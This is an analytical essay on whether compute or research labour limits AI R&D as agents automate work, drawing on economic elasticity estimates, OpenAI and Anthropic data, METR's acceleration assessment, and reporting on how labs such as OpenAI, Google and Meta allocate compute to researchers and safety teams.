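In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider the reverse case, in which a laboratory loses most of its labour. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

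NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers who work for a year. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, who work for a week. It has far more chips, so it uses as much compute in that week as NormalCorp uses in a year. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers who match the world's best and think 50 times as fast, so each does 50 years of thinking in a year.

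Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its time or less. He argues that if losing that much labour slows a company at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better, has to explain why today's companies are just at the point where extra labour stops helping.

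The production function offers one possible explanation. Leaving quality aside, SlowCorp has 1/250 as much labour as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, SlowCorp would be about 125 times slower than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be less than twice as fast. With an elasticity of 1, SlowCorp would be 16 times slower and AutomatedCorp 50 times faster. The argument from symmetry works only if the elasticity is close to or above 1, which is disputed.

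Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection that uses a wheat farm as an analogy. A farm with the right balance of land and water would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. An AI company might have balanced its staff and chips in the same way. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. If labour and compute were in balance only within a narrow range, the field should have left that range long ago. Companies also can't pay for staff who think much faster, so they have never been able to choose the best mix of speed and chips.

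In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader replied that near-frontier experiments should be counted instead of compute. The largest training runs grew along with the stock of chips over the past decade, so the number of these experiments didn't grow. If they are the scarce input, we have no evidence from the past decade about what happens when labour outgrows or falls behind them by a large factor.

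Another reader pointed out that compute grew gradually, so the field had time to adapt. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips for each researcher and working methods designed for far fewer. Some of its slowdown would come from this sudden change and wouldn't affect a company that had always had few people and many chips, so the comparison overstates the value of labour. The same reader expected AutomatedCorp to cope better with its own sudden change, since it would have plenty of thinking time to redesign its methods.

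### The case that compute would bind only late

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, thinks compute would severely limit progress only after labour had grown enormously. The evidence he cites against his view includes a study of American manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment at about 0.7. With equal weights, that would allow progress to become at most six times as fast. Economic estimates more generally, as he understands them, put the maximum speed-up between 2 and 100 times.

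Davidson doubts that such figures carry over to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to equipment often varies only about twofold, while automation could change it many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, because firms invent methods that suit the input they have most of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do the same in days or weeks. But given the lack of data, the true elasticity could be lower than estimated as easily as higher, and finding research methods that use less compute may itself require compute for experiments.

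Factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best instead of the median. But one of Forethought's interviewees thought that random variation in results limits how well anyone, however talented, can choose the next experiment. A reader of *Slow corporations* suspected that the gains from thinking longer about an experiment's design shrink quickly.

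The disagreement over near-frontier experiments matters most to this question. Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labour and the number of experiments then both grow, even if the laboratory buys no more chips.

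A sceptic would object that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't allow more of these if the largest runs keep using all the available compute. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments fell, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. Laboratories may also learn to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

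His historical point is good, but it comes from a period when the largest runs were growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If larger runs helped produce the improvements, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might not keep up that pace.

Davidson also considers the ceilings themselves implausible. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited, superintelligent labour would speed up progress by less than a factor of 10, and doubts any ceiling below 30, because such labour could improve every part of the process and stop unpromising experiments early. But four of the five people Forethought interviewed gave at least one answer that implies a ceiling below 10 under the equal-weights formula, meaning that they expected 900 times the labour to speed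 up progress by less than a factor of about 6.7. Davidson says that a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling.

His last argument is that there are many ways to improve AI, and some need little compute. Better training data or better tools around a model, for example, might be enough. A laboratory would follow whichever route worked best. The 2026 paper describes how this could fail. If a model depends on two components and AI labour can improve only one of them, progress speeds up until the other component holds it back. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

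Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This seems to understate the effect of compute slightly. In the table above, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress 10 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. Progress is much faster in either case, but a threefold gap is large for what he describes as an early stage.

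He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines an intelligence explosion as better software alone improving training, within a year, as much as 100,000 times the compute would.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

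Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation "very loose" in a METR research note (2026). They don't find the evidence overwhelming for any one bottleneck, whether in experiments, data or training compute, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the estimates leave out about directing

All these calculations treat labour as one uniform input. In Forethought's interviews, the 900-fold increase applies equally to programmers, analysts and directors. Whitfill and Wu list this uniform treatment as a limitation of their work, and Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future models. A laboratory therefore can't use an elasticity to work out how many directors it needs or can support, and the limits *C*/*s* and *C*/*c* don't follow from it.

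A good director increases how much the laboratory learns from each chip. If better choices make every experiment twice as informative, the effect in the formula is the same as doubling *C*. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, this raises the ceiling from 2 to 4, which no amount of extra labour could do. So the harder it is to replace compute with labour, the more it matters who decides how to use the compute.

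This makes good directors valuable, but it doesn't show that a laboratory needs many of them. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much a project would gain from allocating its staff and chips better. One estimated a speed-up of 5%, another said allocation didn't matter very much, and a third guessed somewhere between tenfold and a hundredfold.

The elasticity indirectly affects the minimum budget *c*, which falls if careful thought can replace large experiments and otherwise grows with each generation of models.

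Better data could make it possible to measure directing separately from other research labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and to count researchers separately from engineers, so that later estimates can treat them as different inputs. Their survey of managers could also include a question about how much faster the work would go with twice as many people choosing the experiments but the same agents and chips.

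## Has cheap AI labour made compute the scarcer input inside AI laboratories?

Agents have made programming and routine experimental work much more plentiful at the leading laboratories, so compute has probably become scarcer relative to that labour. But no laboratory has published figures that would show this directly, such as how long experiments wait for chips once the code is written, or how many good proposals managers turn down for lack of chips. The available evidence is indirect and consists of a survey that predates agents, OpenAI's internal counts and polls, and an outside assessment of Anthropic.

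### What researchers lacked before agents

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers before AI agents could do research work. Respondents named talent more often than compute as an important factor in a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they could pursue. They also reported rejecting projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute.

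CSET found few differences between researchers at universities and companies. Academics spent less money on compute but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and both groups were about equally worried that a shortage would stop them from making meaningful contributions. The main difference was that academics more often said their need for compute was growing faster than their access to it.

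The importance people placed on compute depended more on how much they used than on where they worked. Heavy users worried more about access and more often made additional compute their top budget priority. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the heaviest users, so an average over the whole field probably understates how much compute mattered to them even then.

"Talent" also covers both the skill to build an experiment and the judgement to choose a good one. Agents now supply a good deal of the skill but much less of the judgement. A team that lacked programmers at the time of the survey might now be limited by a shortage of chips instead, while one that lacked people with good ideas would be in much the same position as before.

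### More experiments per researcher

In its September report, OpenAI says that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, alongside wider use of Codex. In August the number reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly over the same period, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from agents and how much from extra compute.

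The size of the experiments matters too, and OpenAI doesn't report it. Suppose a researcher used to run five experiments a month on 40 chips each, one after another, and agents now let her prepare ten. To run all ten in a month, she has to run two at a time. She could use 80 chips, or she could give each experiment 20 chips and double the number of experiments without any extra compute. With the smaller experiments, she might learn more, because she tests twice as many ideas, or less, because 20 chips may be too few to show whether an idea works.

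Better evidence suggests that agents have relieved one particular labour shortage, that of people to give researchers technical help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to match. TechRadar adds that researchers can now test an experimental tool in a day, which used to take several days.

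If people spend less time waiting for help, they reach the next constraint sooner. OpenAI predicts only that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. In the same passage of its report, it also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At present those tasks include choosing what to study and judging whether a result is real. By OpenAI's account, then, either compute or human judgement could be the scarcer input. TechRadar also points out that more measurable activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster.

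### What the agents cost

AI labour is cheap per task, but researchers now use so much of it that the total cost is large. The table combines daily figures from OpenAI's September report, TechRadar and OpenAI's November report, and multiplies them by 250 working days to give a yearly rate. All amounts use the list prices that outside customers pay.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Per year | 90th percentile, per day | Per year |
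|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $150,000 | over $7,000 | over $1.75 million |
| September | $1,500 | $375,000 | $11,000 | $2.75 million |
| October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

The yearly sums are rough. OpenAI averaged its October figure for agent running time over calendar days. If it averaged spending the same way, daily spending should be multiplied by 365, which would give about $876,000 a year for the median researcher and $8.4 million at the 90th percentile. It is also unclear whether October's rate will last for a year, since the median roughly quadrupled in about two months.

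OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its actual costs are probably lower. But if it could have sold the same capacity to customers, list prices indicate roughly how much revenue it gives up.

At $2.50 an hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for an H100, $2,400 a day rents 40 chips around the clock and $23,000 a day rents about 380. These are probably overestimates, because list prices normally include a profit margin. Even so, 40 chips is a lot compared with the invented laboratory's minimum budget of 100 chips per director. If each of its 100 directors also used 40 chips for agents, the laboratory would need 4,000 chips on top of the 10,000 for experiments.

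Agents increase the demand for compute because they produce more experiments that are ready to run and need chips to run themselves. This is a reason to expect compute to become scarcer as agents improve, even if each task they do gets cheaper.

### What OpenAI's staff would give up

OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people took part.

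The obvious reading is that compute is scarcer than people. If losing 30% of the chips is as bad as losing 40% of the staff, then each percent of compute is worth more than each percent of headcount. The production function from the debate about substitution can turn this into a number. Both losses are supposed to match the value of the same agents, so they should slow research by the same amount:

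0.7^*b* = 0.6^(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the exponent on compute and 1 − *b* is the exponent on labour. The solution is *b* ≈ 0.59, higher than the illustrative 0.45 used earlier, so compute would matter more than labour.

However, this treats headcount as all of a team's labour. The respondents were imagining a team that keeps its agents, which would go on working after some of the people left. If agents do half of the team's work, losing 40% of the people removes only 20% of the labour, and the equation becomes 0.7^*b* = 0.8^(1 − *b*). Then *b* is about 0.38, so labour matters more than compute. The same two survey answers can support opposite conclusions, depending on how much of the work the agents do.

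There are other reasons not to read much into the gap between 30% and 40%. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so perhaps no single person would accept both trades. A team might manage without some of its members for three months but not for a year. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, and they may need little experiment compute themselves. Finally, the trades were hypothetical, and people who like a tool may overstate how much compute they would give up for it.

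Scarcity also depends on the effect of small changes, and these changes are large. A laboratory choosing between another hundred chips and another director needs to know what each would add. A team that already has enough compute for its best experiments could suffer from losing 30% of it and still gain little from a few more chips. The survey also gives no prices, so it can't show whether a million dollars would achieve more if spent on salaries or hardware.

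The answers support the more modest claim that many of OpenAI's research staff value agents enough to say they would accept a much smaller team, or noticeably less compute, to keep them. This is consistent with agents having made some human labour easier to replace, but it doesn't show which input the staff lack most.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If compute were already a tight limit, cheap AI labour should have done little to speed up overall progress. The best evidence on its effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though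 Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR had unusually deep access. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its list of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, headcount, figures on training compute, spending on agents over time, and Anthropic's own surveys of how much AI helps each team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

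METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

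METR judges overall that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, adds that most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, but that considerable disagreement remains within the team.

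METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and we simply subtract AI's contribution of 0.8 times the old rate, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share would have grown since then.

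A doubling is more than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, whose thought experiment about slow companies suggested large gains from extra labour, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. If METR is right, AI labour has sped up Anthropic's research considerably despite any shortage of compute.

### Why a doubling doesn't settle the matter

To infer how scarce compute is, we also need to know how much labour has increased, and estimates of that differ widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because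 a company doesn't speed up as much as the individuals in it.

In a note on Anthropic's coding statistics, Kwa (2026) tries to estimate the same quantity from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean eight times the research. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, all the economic models he tries imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This is a strong assumption, since agents may write longer code than people do. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and the conclusion are his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

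The table shows the pace the equal-weights formula gives for two possible increases in labour if experiment compute stays on its earlier trend. The first is fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues thought was probably too high, and the second is twelvefold, the figure from the Slack polls.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with 12 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
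| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

METR's figure of 1.9 fits a fourfold rise in labour if labour replaces compute fairly easily, in which case Anthropic could still gain a lot from more labour. It fits a twelvefold rise almost as well if labour replaces compute badly, but then progress is already close to its ceiling of 2, and Anthropic would need more compute to go much faster. The doubling is therefore compatible with either a mild or a severe shortage of compute. The gap between 12 times and 2 times could just as well be due to staff overestimating how much the model helped them.

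The estimated pace may also be too high or too low. METR warns that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. But uncutnews.ch lists signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and METR says the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

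### What METR looked for and didn't find

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This is the only published outside judgement on experiment compute at a leading laboratory, but METR has little confidence in it. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR warns, in a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, that it may have missed important ones.

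The public can't check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its general conclusions and to say where they depended on missing material, but it concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

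Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means that laboratories have the most reason to keep secret the data most relevant to whether compute or labour is scarcer.

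Even a more confident finding from METR would not show which input is scarcer. METR looked for limits that would *prevent* further progress, but compute can be a laboratory's scarcest input without preventing progress, as long as the laboratory keeps getting more of it. In the invented laboratory, 100 directors with 100 chips each are the most the hardware can support. If the stock of chips doubles every year, research speeds up and nothing looks blocked, yet at any given moment the laboratory still couldn't give a 101st director enough chips.

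### How much credit should compute get?

METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before, and so can't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up. Training compute may still have grown quickly, and it may explain much of Anthropic's total progress.

On a narrow reading, this leaves out experiment compute, which METR lists separately from training compute when it discusses bottlenecks. Experiment compute might plausibly have grown faster than before. If agents make researchers twice as productive, the researchers have twice as many good experiments to run, and a chip used for research becomes more valuable to the company. Managers would then have a reason to buy more chips for research or move some over from other uses. If they did, part of the speed-up that people credit to AI labour would come from the extra experiments.

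The Cobb-Douglas function, with illustrative exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, suggests how large that part could be. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labour must have risen to about 3.5 times its own trend, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If experiment compute instead rose to twice its trend, labour also needed to rise only to twice its trend. Compute would then multiply the pace by about 1.37 and labour by about 1.46. Measured in logarithms, nearly half of the speed-up would come from compute, even though the researchers would mainly notice the agents.

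This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's guess of 80%. If managers gave research more chips *because* agents had made it more productive, then none of the increase would have happened without agents, including the part that came through compute. Even in that case, labour could not have achieved the whole increase on its own, so a team that gets agents but no additional chips should expect a smaller gain.

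This calculation could easily be wrong. Laboratories commit to data centres long in advance, so they may be unable to increase research compute within a year unless they take it from customers or the main training runs. The added experiments could be less useful than the earlier ones if researchers had already tested their best ideas. The exponents are only illustrative, and with a lower elasticity, extra compute would account for more of the progress in a laboratory where labour has become abundant. OpenAI reports that its available compute and its experiments per person rose together, which would happen if research compute responded to productivity, but also if the company received chips it had ordered before its agents became useful.

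## How do AI laboratories decide which researchers get compute?

At OpenAI and Google, senior managers divide up the compute, and by most accounts they favour work that could improve the company's main language models. Researchers with other ideas can ask for a share, but they compete for it with work on those models and, at Google, with paying customers. Most public information comes from interviews with executives and from journalists' conversations with current and former staff, so it is incomplete.

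### From the company's chips to one experiment

A company first has to split its chips between research, the main training runs and customers. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, has said that leaders focus on giving Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, what it needs to build cutting-edge models (*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, May 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman says the most intense conversations inside the company are about allocating compute (Kim, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, 2026).

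Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, describes how the company's research organisation allocates compute in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), a podcast interview from June. The organisation's three main branches are pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. Each contributes roughly three to five "bets" to the company's research roadmap. Leaders give these bets large blocks of compute and also give managers flexible pools for ideas they believe in. Managers can adjust the prescribed amounts to some extent. Chen says OpenAI has been trying to make its allocation a little more "directive".

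Researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times that draws on ten current and former employees. This doesn't quite match Chen's account, in which a manager can fund a project from a flexible pool. Perhaps only larger requests go to executives, or the system changed between the winter and June.

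Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter. Chen's interviewer had heard that leaders now review about 300 projects every one or two months, and Chen didn't correct him. A researcher whose project takes a year may therefore have to defend it several times.

Three to five bets in each of three branches makes 9 to 15 for the whole organisation. Many people may work on each bet, so this isn't a count of directors, but the split between bets and flexible pools strongly affects how many directors there can be. Suppose the invented laboratory with 10,000 chips reserves 8,000 for ten bets, with one director each, and leaves 2,000 in flexible pools. If a direction still needs at least 100 chips, the pools can support 20 more directors, for a total of 30, although the hardware could support 100. Cutting the reserve to 5,000 chips would make room for another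 30 directors.

### Refusals at OpenAI

People close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests for compute turned down or received too little to validate their research. For the laboratory, granting too little can be worse than refusing, because it uses compute without producing an answer.

Staff on Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, also felt neglected. OpenAI later cancelled Sora. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to cut projects, and that it couldn't prioritize a product so close to entertainment.

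Chen rejected the Financial Times' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects exploring questions beyond any single product. Both accounts could be accurate. Foundational research can be about language models, and Chen didn't say how many of the projects were about something else or how much compute each received. If most received little, many researchers could still be disappointed.

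The best-known dispute involved Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. He had run the team working on reasoning models and belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. Tworek said only that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

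The case is good evidence that seniority can't make up for missing compute, since few researchers could have had a stronger record. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had run out of chips, because if Pachocki thought the approach was wrong, he might have turned it down even with twice as many. But a chief scientist with spare chips can more easily let a respected colleague try something he doubts, so a shortage may have made the disagreement harder to settle.

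Reasoning models once met similar resistance. Chen recalls that when the work began, people at OpenAI asked why they should try something else when they already had "a machine that works". He credits Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to push ahead. Continuous learning seems to have had no such supporter among OpenAI's leaders. Pachocki's good judgement about reasoning is some reason to trust him, but he may still have been wrong about Tworek's idea.

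Tworek has since founded a laboratory called Core Automation. According to The Decoder, the laboratory plans to have small teams and AI agents do work that used to take entire organisations. Agents might replace much of the staff he asked OpenAI for, but he would still need the chips.

### Google's researchers and its customers

In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, photographed a board game and asked Gemini, the company's main AI model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after discussing the idea with colleagues, he concluded that he couldn't get enough compute for it at Google, and he left to found a startup, Elorian.

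By this account, Dai left because he expected a refusal, and he may never have made a formal request. A count of rejected requests would miss people like him, as well as researchers who change their question before they ask. Dai says that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term problems whose solutions could go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find these easier to justify. These researchers still direct experiments, but they choose them partly by guessing what their superiors will support.

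Google said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its top priorities, and that it balances the needs of customers and users against long-term investment in research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has acknowledged that the company is short of compute in the near term. Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, had a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracts.

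Google is therefore short of compute partly because it sells compute to other companies. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 20% of the AI chips Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. It argues that Google Cloud has won an internal contest with the Gemini team over compute, though this is the opinion of outside analysts. Google replaced DeepMind's leadership in August, just before the analysis was written, so the process that Dai describes may also have changed.

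Google used to divide compute differently. Until 2023 it had a separate laboratory called Google Brain, where researchers pursued their own interests with little supervision. Each received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Dai and Anna Goldie, another former researcher, compare the system to a stock market. Goldie says people pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

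Under a system like this, everyone has a small budget they can use without permission. If each of four researchers has credits for 25 chips and an experiment needs 100, none of them can run it alone, but they can take turns using all 100. All four then choose experiments, though each gets only a quarter of the time. The price of credits would also have shown how scarce compute was each week, which is hard to see when managers decide case by case.

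Brain's system worked partly because a meaningful project needed much less compute in those years. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023 to catch up in language models. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says compute is scarce while the company is training a large model. He says one large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

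Other researchers stay and work on what the company wants. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that some people at top laboratories work on language models although they are more interested in other subjects. Researchers who join the big training run get compute, promotion and a share of the credit, while those who don't may get no chips.

### Meta's offer to recruits

Meta has used compute to attract researchers. In July 2025, while recruiting for a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher", according to GuruFocus' *Meta Bets Big on AI With First Supercluster Coming Online in 2026*. In the same post, quoted at greater length by TweakTown, he promised the industry's "most elite and talent-dense team". In an interview quoted by AI News, he called having the most compute per researcher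 a strategic advantage both for doing the work and for "attracting the best people".

A company can raise compute per researcher by buying more chips or by hiring fewer people. In 2025, Meta was buying chips while keeping its core research team small. Analysts at SemiAnalysis thought that July that Meta was going from a shortage of chips to having a great deal of compute per researcher. Its central research group, TBD Lab, reportedly had about 50 members in September. According to Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said that one person who didn't pull their weight would do far more harm in that group than elsewhere in the company.

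That argument is about how teams work and would apply even if chips were unlimited. Zuckerberg still seems to hold this view. According to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*, a short summary of a 2026 podcast, he thinks a very strong group of one or two dozen people is enough to make progress. If he is right, a laboratory might choose to have only a few people direct research long before it ran out of compute for more.

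Compute per researcher is also an average, so it is a poor measure of how much each person can decide. Suppose a laboratory has 50 researchers and 100,000 chips, or 2,000 chips each. If one large training run uses 90,000 of the chips, only 200 per researcher remain for everything else. Zuckerberg's statements don't show whether Meta's recruits had a great deal of influence over the main run or little say in how to use the large machines around them.

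Access to compute also did not keep everyone at Meta. Ethan Knight left the superintelligence team after less than a month and returned to OpenAI. Goldie says Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left to start her own company. Researchers evidently value compute enough for companies to bargain with it, but some want something else more, such as the freedom to make their own decisions.

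### Would more chips have meant more directors?

These cases support the idea that a research director without compute directs research in name only. Tworek and Dai both had experience and a question they wanted to pursue, but according to published accounts, neither could get the compute to pursue it where he worked. If compute also sets the number of directors, laboratories with more chips should have more directors, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

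OpenAI's available compute grew significantly in 2026, yet in June Chen described a narrower set of bets, and by September Brockman was defending the cancellation of projects. The minimum budget for a research direction may have risen as models grew, so that the extra chips could not support more directions. Or OpenAI's leaders may have preferred larger bets because of competition. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3. Brockman's reasons for focusing included the crowded field and how fast the technology was improving, as well as the shortage of compute.

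The 2024 pause at Google is better evidence that compute is the limit. Those projects were already under way, and Dai says they stopped because a large training run needed the chips, so a change of mind about the science probably wasn't the reason. With enough chips for both, Google could have kept them going. Still, managers had decided that the training run mattered more.

A laboratory could test whether a shortage of chips limits how many people direct its research by recording how much compute each researcher requested, how much they received and why. When a new data centre opened, managers could check whether the extra compute went to proposals they had previously rejected for lack of chips or to existing projects. If it mostly went to existing projects, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation for the number of people directing research.

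A company's refusal to give a researcher compute also needn't reduce the number of people directing research in the field. Dai, Goldie and Tworek later founded companies where they could choose the research. Goldie says she now has about as much compute as Google offered her to stay, and no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission. Founders do have a commercial reason to speak well of their own resources. Her company had also raised $335 million, and few researchers could follow the three founders' example.

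## How much compute do safety teams get, and how do they divide it among overseers?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They expected AI to do much of the work, and the team's stated goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.) That plan would take a lot of chips even if the team stayed small.

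### A pledge of 20%

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI folded it into its other research after Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024 (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported his statement and a team member's account that the team couldn't do its work because OpenAI often denied its requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

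About six people who knew the team told Fortune much the same. They said the team's compute never came close to 20% of the company's total, yet OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. According to Quartz's summary of Fortune's reporting, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, turned down requests that went beyond the team's existing budget.

These sources are anonymous, some may have been bitter about the team's end, and the articles may rely on some of the same people. But their accounts agree on the main point. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives a much lower figure. It says the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, but doesn't explain how the magazine arrived at the number.

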